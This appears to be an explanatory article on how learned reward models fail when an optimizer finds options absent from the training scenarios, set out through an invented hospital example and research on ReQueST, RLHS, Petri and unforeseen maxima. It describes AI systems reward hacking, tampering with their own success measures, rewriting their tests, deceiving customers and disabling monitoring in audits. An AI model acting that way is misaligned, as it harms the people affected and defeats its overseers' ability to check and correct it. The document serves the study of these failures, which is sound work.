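# The capability gap between scenario generators and the optimizer of a value model

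## How a value model learns from scenarios and is then optimized

A value model is a learned function that scores options by how much people would approve of them. An option can be an answer or a plan, together with its consequences. AI developers train value models on human judgements and then use the scores to steer other systems. The most prominent example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning text-predicting language models into assistants. Most papers call value models "reward models".

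A value model learns from people's judgments, and people can only judge the cases they are shown. A scenario generator, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, supplies these cases. An optimizer then searches for options that the value model scores highly. The optimizer may know more than the generator did, try more options, or have more ways to act, and this advantage is the capability gap. It matters in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, because a strong optimizer can find an option unlike anything people judged, and the value model will still score it.

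### From scenarios to a score

Developers learn the score from examples because nobody can write down an exact formula for it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, treats preference data as a stand-in for that formula. People usually provide this data by comparing answers. Having them write ideal answers would be more direct, but Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that this costs too much at scale and that people are often better at choosing between two options than at producing a good one.

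In an invented example, a hospital wants an AI system to draw up its plan for the coming year. A planning assistant proposes 1,000 plans, with changes such as weekend clinics, a second operating theatre or a different shift pattern, and forecasts the waiting list and patients' health under each. The assistant writes plausible plans, but a generator could also construct the cases that would teach the value model most, which is called reward-query synthesis. Doctors and patients, who care about health, then compare the plans in pairs, each plan against ten others, for a total of 5,000 comparisons. In all 1,000 plans, a shorter waiting list happens to go with healthier patients.

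Next comes the fitting. The value model is typically a language model with one extra output layer, which turns a piece of text into a single number. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on the subject, derives the usual training rule from a 1952 model by the statisticians Bradley and Terry, in which the chance that a judge prefers one option to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For each comparison, training reduces this loss:

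L(θ) = −log σ( r_θ(x, y_chosen) − r_θ(x, y_rejected) )

Here x is the request, the two y's are the options that the judge chose and rejected, r_θ is the value model with adjustable parameters θ, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen option scores well above the rejected one, and it grows when the order is wrong. For example, the loss is about 0.13 if the chosen plan scores two points higher than the rejected one and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Adding 100 points to every plan's score doesn't change the loss, so the scale has no natural point above which a plan counts as acceptable.

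Two different scores fit the hospital's comparisons equally well. One rises as patients' health improves, and the other rises as the list gets shorter. Both rank the 1,000 plans in the same order, so more comparisons among those plans would not distinguish them. Suppose the value model learns the score based on the list, whose length appears as a plain number in every forecast, and gives one point for every 1,000 names removed from a list of 10,000. That score is the proxy reward, which the optimizer will maximize. The true reward, which would reflect what people want, rises with patients' health. So far, nobody at the hospital has evidence that the two differ.

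### Two ways to search for a high score

Developers then usually freeze the value model and optimize against it. The simplest method is best-of-N sampling, which draws N options from a starting system, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. As Sun and van der Schaar note, only the order of the scores matters for this purpose, so a badly calibrated value model can still lead to good choices.

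The weekend clinics would cut the hospital's list from 10,000 to 6,000 and score 4 points. Another plan sends every patient a letter and deletes anyone who has not replied within a week. It scores 9.5 points because only 500 names remain on the list, but thousands of people go untreated and get sicker. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.5-point gap corresponds to a prediction that judges would prefer the removal plan 99.6% of the time. Suppose the assistant writes such a plan once in 10,000 attempts. The plan then appears in about 0.1% of searches with N = 10 and 63% of searches with N = 10,000, and the search selects it whenever it appears.

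Reinforcement learning changes the system itself, so that it produces high-scoring options more often. Left alone, this process can carry the system a long way from where it began, and the standard remedy is a penalty for drift. Writing π for the system in training and π_ref for the starting system, the objective is

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D_KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the options that the system in training produces, of the logarithm of how many times more likely this system is to produce an option than the starting system was. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift from the starting system. The same ratio with the scenario generator in the denominator is called the density ratio, and it limits how far the value model's average error can grow when the options come from the optimizer instead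 of the generator.

Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* that the best possible system under this objective multiplies each option's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the assistant begins by proposing weekend clinics one time in ten and the removal plan one time in 10,000, so the clinics are 1,000 times more likely. At β = 1, the removal plan's 5.5-point lead multiplies its relative odds by about 245, and the clinics remain roughly four times more likely. At β = 0.5, the multiplier is about 60,000, and the removal plan becomes sixty times more likely than the clinics. The penalty holds a bad option back only in proportion to how rare it was at the start, so a large enough lead in score overcomes it.

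KL divergence also gives a rough measure of how strongly a search has optimized. For best-of-N it equals log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 for N = 1,000 and about 10 for N = 60,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this measure in the experiment that most later work builds on. A large reward model stood in for human judges, and smaller value models learned from its comparisons. As the researchers optimized harder against a learned model, the true score, given by the large model, rose at first and then fell. This happened under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning needed far more KL for the same effect, so KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

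In that experiment, the drift penalty had little effect beyond that of stopping training early. At any distance from the starting system, runs with the penalty had no higher true scores than runs without it, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Lambert reports that the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large language models built for long tasks with tools, drop the penalty altogether. He connects its declining use to rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests, which are much less prone to this kind of exploitation. No program can check whether a hospital plan is good for patients, so a value model like the hospital's still needs some kind of limit.

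### Three ways the removal plan gets through

Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward in a way that people do not want, as happened at the hospital. The process could have failed to stop the removal plan at any of three points, and each needs a different repair.

The plan may never have been among the scenarios. If the assistant writes such a plan once in 10,000 attempts, a set of 1,000 plans contains none about nine times in ten. The value model then has to score the plan using only its general rule about lists. Gao and colleagues describe the same pattern with the length of answers. If longer answers are always better in the judged data, a value model can learn that length is good without limit, and they had seen optimized systems write very long answers where a short one would have been better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues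 (2026), makes the more general point that strong optimization moves a system towards outputs that were scarce in the data behind the value model, where superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a mathematical model in which the achievable gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of judged comparisons and K is the KL budget. A bigger search, meaning a larger K, stops helping once K exceeds log M. More comparisons raise the ceiling, but slowly, so going from 600 to 300,000 raises it by about 40%. Part of the reason is that an option that appears in no comparison keeps an average expected reward, however much data there is about the others. In the paper's experiments, where a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for people, the best gain did follow the square root of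 log M closely. However, the mathematics assumes that the reward of one option carries no information about the reward of another, whereas real value models generalize. Generalizing lets the hospital's model score thousands of plans that nobody judged, but it also leads the model to give the removal plan 9.5 points.

The removal plan may instead have been in the set, but people misjudged it. Perhaps its description read "list validated, 9,500 inactive entries closed", and busy doctors took this for useful record cleanup. The value model would then correctly learn that people approve of the plan, and adding more plans with the same wording would make the error worse. The experiment by Gao and colleagues excludes this kind of error because its artificial judge is right by definition, but they cite a real case in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it had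 grasped a ball. The fix is to give the judges better information or more time.

Alternatively, people saw the plan, understood it and rejected it, but the value model failed to learn this. One plan in 1,000 appears in ten of the 5,000 comparisons. Getting all ten wrong by 5.5 points would add only about 0.01 to the average loss, so training would put little pressure on the model to drop a rule that works everywhere else. Lambert notes that reward models also usually make only one pass through their data, to avoid memorizing it. Small datasets make the problem much worse. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, value models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons brought no improvement, but four times as many comparisons helped a good deal. The remedy is therefore more data of the relevant kind, or perhaps a larger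 value model.

### What the capability gap consists of

An optimizer can have more knowledge, a larger search budget or more available actions than the scenario generator. Any one of these advantages could be enough to produce the removal plan.

An optimizer can know things that the scenario generator does not. Suppose an obscure regional rule allows a hospital to strike off patients who do not answer a letter. The planning assistant has never come across the rule, so none of its 1,000 plans uses it, but an optimizer that has read the regulations can build a plan around it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an extreme version of this advantage. Its agent knows the environment and chooses the actions that maximize a proxy reward, while the proxy carries no information about the environment beyond what the true reward contains. The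 paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent of this kind brings about catastrophic outcomes, although random or simple behaviour would have been safe. The agent is idealized, so how far the theorem applies to real systems depends on whether they meet its conditions. The hospital example is similar in that a planner ignorant of the rule could not have done this particular damage.

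A larger search budget can give the optimizer an advantage over the generator without any new knowledge. The assistant could have written the removal plan, but probably did not in 1,000 attempts. An optimizer that draws 60,000 plans from the same assistant will almost certainly find one. The best-of-N results of Gao and colleagues are close to a pure case of this, because the researchers drew both the judged answers and the search candidates from the starting system. The true score still fell once the search went far enough, so an optimizer does not have to be more capable than the generator to find what it missed.

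Available actions are the least visible of the three. The assistant writes plans for managers to carry out, and a manager might balk at deleting 9,500 patients. An optimizer with write access to the booking system can change the measurement itself, by closing the patients' records directly or by changing the date from which the hospital counts a wait. People who judge written plans have no reason to consider edits to a database. Wang and colleagues collect comparable cases from AI agents that work with software tools, including agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their code.

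Misjudged plans and unlearned lessons can cause problems even when the optimizer is no more capable than the generator. The capability gap causes harm through plans missing from the scenarios, because the optimizer's extra knowledge, search and actions give it options that the generator would be unlikely to propose. The generator may not need to propose the removal plan itself. A milder case might be enough, such as a plan that moves patients to another hospital's list and leaves their health unchanged, because it would break the link between short lists and healthy patients before the value model came to rely on it. But someone would have to think of that case too. Can a generator that knows less, searches less and can do less than the optimizer put the right cases before the judges in time?

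## How scenarios are generated before deployment

A generator can construct unusual cases on purpose instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm for this called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). Researchers later tried the same approach with human judges, and language models now write many of the scenarios that developers use to test AI systems. The results depend heavily on what the generator already contains.

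### How ReQueST builds a scenario

ReQueST begins with a program that takes random actions in its environment. A neural network learns from the results to predict which state will follow each action. Another model learns what typical starting states look like. Together, the two models form a generator that can produce trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions, and estimate how likely each one is.

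The generator then constructs a few trajectories, and a person labels every step as good, unsafe or neutral. Four neural networks learn to predict these labels. Each label carries a fixed reward, such as 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe, and a step's score is the average of these rewards weighted by each label's predicted probability. This gives the scale a natural zero, which the hospital's pairwise comparisons could not provide. The generator uses the updated value model to construct more trajectories, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with the scores. A planner, which is the optimizer here, starts choosing actions in a new environment only after that.

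To construct a trajectory τ, the generator searches for the one that maximizes

J(τ) + λ · log p_φ(τ)

Here J(τ) measures how useful labelling the trajectory would be, p_φ(τ) is its probability under the environment model, and λ weights the second term. Ideally, J would be the improvement in the final agent's performance that the labels would bring. Calculating this would require knowing the environment in which the agent will work, which Reddy and colleagues assume the generator does not know. They instead use four rougher measures and build a separate trajectory for each.

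One measure is uncertainty, which is high when the four networks disagree about the labels. At the hospital, this search would find the removal plan if some networks had learned to score patients' health and others the length of the list. If all four had learned to score the list, they would agree on 9.5 points and the search would miss the plan. Searching for high predicted reward avoids this problem, because people then see whatever the value model currently scores highest and can correct it. The generator also searches for low predicted reward, which adds unsafe behaviour that is rare in ordinary data, and for novelty, meaning distance from the trajectories that people have already labelled.

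The second term of the objective keeps the scenario plausible. Suppose the hospital's generator searches for high predicted reward. The weekend clinics, which the hospital's assistant proposes far more often, score 4 − 2.3λ, and the removal plan scores 9.5 − 9.2λ. The removal plan therefore goes to the judges only if λ is below about 0.8. Similarly, the drift penalty stops the optimizer from choosing the removal plan unless β is below about 0.8. In this example, a generator that stays closer to familiar plans than the later optimizer does will miss the plan that the optimizer finds. But if λ is low, people may not understand the resulting scenarios, or the scenarios may never occur in practice.

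### Results with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks, with three random seeds for each. The "users" were programs with access to the correct labels, so the experiments could not show what happens when people misjudge a scenario. They mainly compared ReQueST with two simpler generators that could only use behaviour from the training environment. One took random actions, and the other took the actions that the current value model scored highest.

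In the navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal region on a square map without entering a trap. During training it started in the lower left corner, far from the trap, and in the test it started in the upper right corner, close to it. ReQueST's value model classified every unsafe state as unsafe, and the agent never entered the trap. With the simpler generators, the value model classified none of the unsafe states as unsafe, and the agent failed 75% of the time, because neither generator had produced states in the trap during training and so nobody had labelled any.

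The same task produced a small case of reward hacking, which ReQueST found and corrected before deployment. In the first labelled examples, states near the start were neutral and states further up and to the right, inside the goal, were good. The value model generalized that states even further in that direction would also be good, much as the hospital's model generalized about short lists. When ReQueST searched for high predicted reward, it proposed points in the far corner. The simulated user labelled them neutral, and the error went away.

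The digit task used single images instead of behaviour. The training environment contained handwritten digits from 5 to 9, and the test contained only digits from 0 to 4. ReQueST classified the test digits much better than a method that could only use labels for the training digits. In the third task, a top-down car racing game, training and testing used the same starting states. ReQueST still did better, mainly because the simpler generators produced repetitive scenarios that rarely showed the car leaving the road.

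These gains depended on the test environment differing from the training environment. When the researchers tested the digit and navigation agents in their training environments, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods, and sometimes worse. Constructed scenarios take labelling effort away from ordinary cases, so they are useful when deployment will differ from training.

ReQueST's search led to clearly better driving in the racing game than drawing trajectories at random from the same generator, but in the other two tasks it mainly made learning faster. No single search objective was best in every task. Removing the search for low predicted reward hurt most in car racing, where unsafe states were otherwise rare, while removing the search for uncertainty hurt in the other tasks. The search for novelty helped with digits at first but later hurt. Its images were far from the labelled ones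 by the chosen distance measure, but they tended to look like the same few digits.

The best λ also varied by task. An intermediate value worked best for digits. Navigation required λ = 0, although the researchers had designed the task to require it. In car racing, forcing every trajectory to follow the learned model of the environment exactly worked best, because freer searches produced videos that were hard to interpret. The researchers compared these settings by performance in the test environment. Before deployment, a developer has no such results and must choose how unusual to make the scenarios by guessing how different deployment will be.

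### What the generator already contained

ReQueST succeeded with unfamiliar digits because the researchers trained its image generator on all ten digits, including the five that the training environment did not show. They explain in a footnote that this simplified the experiments and let ReQueST construct the missing digits.

The navigation generator had a similar advantage. Its trajectories were a single step from the starting corner, and with λ = 0 that step could end anywhere on the map. A real agent would have needed more than 140 steps at top speed to cross from one corner to the other. ReQueST only had to query enough points on a small map whose boundaries it already had. It did not have to find a route to the trap, and the researchers had written the rules of motion into the generator by hand, so it did not have to learn them.

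In all the tasks that involved planning, the planner used the same model of the environment as the generator, so it could not use a shortcut or tool that the generator's model lacked. In car racing, the generator built trajectories of 50 steps and the planner looked 50 steps ahead.

Reddy and colleagues do not discuss a capability gap, but their method implies that there was almost none. The optimizer had no knowledge or actions that the generator lacked, and it searched in a similar way. The experiments therefore tested whether constructed scenarios can prepare a value model for a different starting state, or for different digits, when the generator can already represent them. They did not test what happens when the optimizer can find options that the generator cannot represent. Further experiments could test this by training the image generator on only the digits 5 to 9, or by giving the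 planner a door on the map that the generator's model leaves out.

One possible safeguard is to have the optimizer share the generator's model of the world. A developer who can restrict the optimizer to planning with that model removes its advantage in knowledge, but also makes the system less capable. The hospital's optimizer, for example, could not use the obscure rule about unanswered letters until the generator's model included it. The restriction would be difficult to apply to a language model that has read the regulations during training.

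### Human judges and learned simulators

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors and the flat map with a 3D arena. The agent saw the arena through a first-person camera and had to collect up to three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge. In the other, the distance between two red blocks determined the agent's reward, so an agent that pushed a block was tampering with the measurement of its own success, much like an optimizer that edits the hospital's booking records.

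Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arenas while trying to avoid the dangers, and their recordings were used to train a simulator that predicted the camera's view. One contractor then watched simulated video clips and drew a curve for each, showing how well the agent was doing at every moment. The contractor spent eight hours on the first 500 clips, which came from random actions, and two hours on another 200, which the generator had constructed to get the highest or lowest scores from the current value model.

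In the arena with the edge, training this way involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning. All of ReQueST's falls during training were slips by the contractors as they explored, whereas the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. However, the ReQueST agent collected only two apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three. In the arena with the blocks, the standard agent pushed the blocks as far apart as possible, which fixed its reward at a high level and left it barely able to do the task. Only the ReQueST agent learned to collect apples there.

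In one comparison, the researchers removed every recording in which a contractor fell or touched a block, trained a new simulator on the rest, and collected new judgements. The resulting agent was about as safe as before. The contractors had been told to give the lowest score whenever the agent came too close to the edge, so the value model could learn to discourage falls without anyone watching one. A generator may therefore prevent a harm it cannot depict, if it can depict something close to that harm that people recognize as dangerous.

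But some harms have no warning zone around them. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where there are almost no states between a safe grip and a broken cup. The hospital has a similar problem. Closing the records of fifty patients who moved away years ago is sensible maintenance, and a doctor who approves it gives the value model no evidence that closing 9,500 records would be harmful.

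The experiment also showed how hard it is to tell in advance whether the scenarios are sufficient. The researchers tested each value model on judged clips they had held back, but the results were a poor guide to how well the agent would perform. They suspected this was partly because the clips did not necessarily represent the situations the agent would get into. They chose the settings of their value models by running agents in the arena, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real application.

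A hand-written bonus also led to unexpected behavior. The contractors' curves rewarded closeness to an apple, so an agent could score well by standing next to one forever. To prevent this, the researchers added 100 points whenever the predicted score rose to a high level and then suddenly dropped, which normally meant that the agent had eaten the apple. Some agents learned to trigger the bonus repeatedly by approaching an apple, turning sharply away so that the score dropped, and then turning back. The generator had searched only for extremes of the learned score, while the agent maximized that score plus the bonus, so the search was unlikely to reveal the trick in advance. To expose this kind of problem, the generator has to search the complete objective that the optimizer will use.

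The quality of the simulator was another limit. Apples sometimes flickered in and out of view, and long clips could degrade into a jumble of colours. The instructions told contractors to draw a zero when they could not tell what was happening. This was sensible for a blurry clip, but it taught the value model a neutral score for situations that the simulator could not depict clearly. More judgements would probably not have helped much, because the agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 clips.

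The method also assumes that people can recognize an unsafe state, or at least the states around it. Rahtz and colleagues think this is reasonable for current practical tasks but warn that future systems may find forms of tampering that people cannot recognize.

### Showing judges the consequences

Even when the scenarios include a harmful option, people may approve it because they cannot foresee its consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tried to solve this with hindsight simulation, which simulates the consequences before asking people for a judgement. At the hospital, doctors would see a simulated account of how the removed patients were doing six months later before they rated the plan.

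The researchers tested the method on chatbots that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the price and features of three products, while a simulated customer had to rely on its advice. A larger language model acted as the customer, simulated the result of the purchase and compared pairs of conversations. The researchers trained the chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons. The true reward was −1 if the customer bought a product that lacked what they needed and 0 if they bought nothing. A suitable product earned a higher reward the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

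When customers rated the chatbot immediately after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the true reward fell below zero, meaning customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to make false claims, for instance that a television had 8K resolution. When customers saw the simulated result of the purchase before rating, satisfaction and true reward both rose, and the chatbot admitted that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. Most of this evidence comes from simulated customers, but an online study with human participants also found that true reward and satisfaction were higher with hindsight.

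A chatbot can influence what customers expect, but it cannot control the simulation as long as the simulator has no access to the conversation. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can therefore make mistakes without giving the chatbot a reason to deceive anyone. The simulator could even be the chatbot's own model of the world.

This protects the judges from persuasive descriptions, such as the one that makes the removal plan look like record cleanup, but not from errors in the simulation. If the hospital's simulator tracks only patients who are still on the list, the removed patients disappear from the simulated future too, and the plan looks as good in hindsight as it did at first. The shopping experiment largely avoided this problem because the consequence was whether a product had a certain feature, which the researchers had specified in advance. Hindsight simulation also has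 to start from a proposed plan, so it cannot evaluate plans that no generator proposes.

### Language models as scenario writers

For AI assistants, a scenario is more likely to be a described situation than a path across a map, and language models can write such descriptions quickly. The best-documented examples come from auditing, in which developers test how a finished model behaves, rather than from training value models. But both tasks require scenarios that reveal problems before deployment.

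In Petri, an open-source auditing tool from the AI company Anthropic, a person writes a "seed instruction" that describes a situation and what to look for. An auditor model then invents the details, plays the users and the software tools, and adapts to what the tested model does. Afterward, a judge model scores the conversation. In one sample seed, the tested model reviews a hospital patient's case and finds a memo stating that administrators will shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments. The model is able to switch off a monitoring system, and the scenario tests whether it does. The person who wrote the seed came up with the monitoring switch, leaving the auditor to fill in details such as the patient's history.

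Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) applied 111 seeds to 14 models and brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic reports that models available at the time were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at turning one seed into many variants, and that the auditor's abilities limit what an audit can cover. For example, an auditor may be unable to simulate complicated software or a specialist field, and a more capable optimizer could have an advantage there. Newer models may well be better at inventing scenarios, but the current documentation for Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* still describes scenarios that start from a seed, and the tool comes with more than 170 seeds.

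Bloom, a related tool, needs less human input (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). Given a description of a behaviour, a language model writes scenarios designed to bring it out. To test the method, the researchers instructed models to show ten different quirks, such as flattery or growing more and more cheerful, and compared them with ordinary models. Bloom told the two apart for nine of the ten quirks, even without example conversations. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. So language models can write effective scenarios for a behaviour that somebody has already described. The difficulty at the hospital, however, was that nobody had thought of removing patients.

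The choice of model used to write scenarios also affects what they cover. Gupta and colleagues asked four language models for 100 questions each that would test for political bias. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly wrote requests for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly wrote questions about policy. GPT-5's questions were almost all politically neutral, and Grok 4's leaned Democratic more often than any other model's. Using several models could even out these differences, but it would not have filled every gap, because none of the models wrote many questions about culture. Adding examples or web access did not change this.

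Audit developers also have to choose between realistic and informative scenarios, as ReQueST's users did when they set λ. A model that realizes it is in a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that rejects implausible moves by the auditor. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47%. But several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the conversations, the researchers thought that some models had probably missed the opportunities to misbehave, which now came later and among more routine material. A lower rate of bad behaviour in a more realistic test can therefore mean that the test has become less informative.

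Anthropic distinguishes unrealistic details that are merely clumsy, such as a user who behaves implausibly, from the unusual powers or conflicting goals that a seed needs to provoke the behaviour. A realism filter has to remove only the clumsy details, but Anthropic says the boundary is not always clear. This matters for a future optimizer because its options may look unrealistic to anyone judging by what present systems do. Anthropic does advise seed writers to consider behaviours that would become relevant only in more capable models, and to look for ideas in real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues.

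For Petri 3.0, Anthropic added an option to run tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in deployment. This makes the setting more realistic, but the events in it remain just as unusual. It also narrows the gap in available actions, since the tested model can use the same software as the deployed one.

### Measuring the variety of scenarios

Researchers usually check model-written scenarios by measuring how much they differ. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), a benchmark for how AI agents handle private information, contains 160 such scenarios. It converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.42 overall and 0.66 for scenarios from the same sector. This is good evidence that the scenarios are not paraphrases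 of each other. But the hospital's 1,000 plans could pass the same test even though none of them separates a short list from healthy patients.

Counting distinct failures is a more demanding approach. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses language models to write traffic situations in which a self-driving system collides with another vehicle. It reduces each situation to a "fingerprint" and divides the number of different fingerprints among the collisions by the number of scenarios run. This ratio averaged 0.90, compared with 0.64 and 0.52 for two earlier methods. By this measure, language models can produce varied failures as well as varied descriptions. But the researchers choose which features go into the fingerprint, and a collision that differs only in other features counts as a repeat.

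Other measures compare a generated set with examples from people. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) does this for fictional characters that language models play. It draws a neighbourhood around each human example and measures the share of neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated character. The paper notes that characters lying along a single line can score 0.89 while varying in only one way, so it also measures how many dimensions the characters occupy. If researchers applied the method to scenarios, it could show that a language model had missed something people think of, but not what both had missed, because a scenario outside all the human neighbourhoods adds nothing to the score, even if it is the one an optimizer would choose.

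## Why an optimizer selects options the scenarios missed

Even a varied set of scenarios can leave out the option that scores highest. In *Unforeseen maximum*, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a designer who tells an AI system to produce smiles and expects it to make people happy. The system could produce far more smiles by turning all the matter it can reach into molecular smiley faces.

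Two searches take place in this story. The designer considers a set of options Π_N, finds that π₁ gets the highest score U, and confirms that π₁ is also good by the designer's own standard V. The AI system searches another set, Π_M. It contains π₁, but also an option π₀ that the designer never considered. There is an unforeseen maximum when

E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁] while E[V | π₀] ≪ E[V | π₁]

where E[U | π] is the score expected from option π, and ≪ means "much less than". At the hospital, U is the proxy reward, V is the true reward, and Π_N is the set of 1,000 plans. Suppose the weekend clinics are the best of these, with 4 points. The removal plan is π₀, with 9.5. The hospital may be quite right that the clinics score well and help patients. But to conclude that the optimizer will choose them, it would have to know that no attainable plan scores higher.

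Yudkowsky's real example comes from a 2009 talk by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that an AI system should maximize its gains in compressing what it senses. Schmidhuber expected such a system to do science and make art. In the question session, Yudkowsky replied that it could instead build a device that encrypts simple streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the keys, so that data that looked random compresses very well. The example shows how easily one designer, even an expert, can overlook an option that another person can think of.

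Schmidhuber's goal was a formula, whereas a value model learns its scores from judgements. Yudkowsky describes a closely related problem, a "context disaster", which also applies to learned scores. In his description, Π_N is the set of options an AI system has during development, and Π_M is the set it has after becoming more capable. The system may behave well throughout development because the option π₀ is not yet available to it. Yudkowsky adds that there is no particular reason to expect the maximum of a large, complicated learned function to be somewhere safe.

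Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* suggests that designers overlook these options because people mostly search for solutions they would like. Someone trying to open a stuck jar, for example, doesn't think of dynamite. The article also raises an objection, that chess players do manage to search for opponents' moves that would hurt them. Perhaps people can take another point of view, but only with deliberate effort. They may also stop too early, for example by noticing that happy people smile without asking what would produce the most smiles. The article presents all this as speculation and cites no experiments.

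Adding the missed option to the scenarios may not be enough either. Yudkowsky warns that if a designer penalizes π₀, the next-best option is often similar and still bad. If the hospital's judges reject deleting patients who do not answer a letter, the optimizer might move those patients to a "deferred" list that nobody counts.

### What a weaker mind cannot list

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but can be confident that it will not knock the board over. In tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player cannot surprise someone who knows the basic strategy.

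In the strong form, people would not recognize a successful strategy even if shown it in advance. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the 11th century, who would lack the facts needed to see why it would cool a house. In such a case, the judges would fail as well as the scenario generator. A plan could appear among the hospital's scenarios and still provide no useful training data for the value model, because no doctor could tell what the plan would do.

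Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) gives a short proof that people cannot precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do. If they could, they could make the same decisions themselves and would be just as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter. The proof works only for a very broad kind of prediction. For example, someone can predict a perfect tic-tac-toe player without matching its abilities elsewhere. Yampolskiy also accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and he quotes critics who think much more is predictable, including the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argues that the laws of physics rule out some possibilities however capable a system becomes.

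A scenario generator does not need to make the kind of prediction that Yampolskiy rules out, because even a scenario milder than the removal plan could have prevented the hospital's problem. But the most predictable thing about a strong optimizer is that it will choose a high-scoring option, and both the clinics and the removal plan score high.

In "The Role of War Games and Exercises", a chapter in the 1987 book *Managing Nuclear Operations*, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that a person, however rigorous the analysis, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him" (quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, 2020). He was arguing for war games, in which another player can make a move that the planner would never have thought of. His remark is therefore about what one person can list. A hospital that adds nurses, auditors and a second AI model to its scenario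 writers will probably cover more, as long as they think differently from each other, but it will still miss options that none of them could think of.

### Whether the premises hold

An optimizer does harm in this way only if it reaches options that the scenarios left out, the value model overrates some of those options, and an overrated one scores higher than the good options available.

The optimizer can usually reach more options than the scenario generator because it searches more, knows more or can take more actions. The exceptions are small, closed settings such as tic-tac-toe, and the ReQueST experiments, in which the generator and the planner shared one model of the world. Yudkowsky notes that a capable system might escape even a closed setting by acting on the physical world outside it. He also notes that a system less capable than people overall can surprise them by searching where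 they find it hard to look.

It is less certain that the value model will overrate such an option, because value models generalize. The agents that Rahtz and colleagues trained without any recordings of falls still avoided the edge, since people had marked the area near it as dangerous. However, developers' usual measurements give little assurance about rare options. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, assume only that a value model is accurate on typical responses from the starting system, which they measure by how often it picks the wrong one of two such responses. The assistant writes the removal plan once in 10,000 attempts, so getting every comparison with that plan wrong would raise a value model's error rate by only about 0.02 percentage points.

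An optimizer selects an overrated option only if it outscores the other options available. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses a system that draws N responses, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining one with the highest learned reward. The filter mistakenly passes some unsafe responses. Suppose that 1% of draws are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe response. The system then returns an unsafe response at least 63% of the time with N = 100 and at least 99% of the time with N = 500.

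More generally, the outcome depends on how often safe and unsafe responses reach very high scores. If unsafe responses dominate the highest scores, the optimizer becomes practically certain to select one as N grows. If safe responses dominate instead, the same bounds imply that more search makes an unsafe choice less likely, even with an imperfect value model.

The filter's average error is not enough to determine which case applies. In one example from Wachi and colleagues, an unsafe response with a probability of one in 10,000 gives the filter a root-mean-square error of at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet with about 46,000 draws, that response is 99% likely to be selected. In the researchers' experiments, unsafe selections increased with N mainly because unsafe responses more often outranked every safe one, not simply because more of them appeared.

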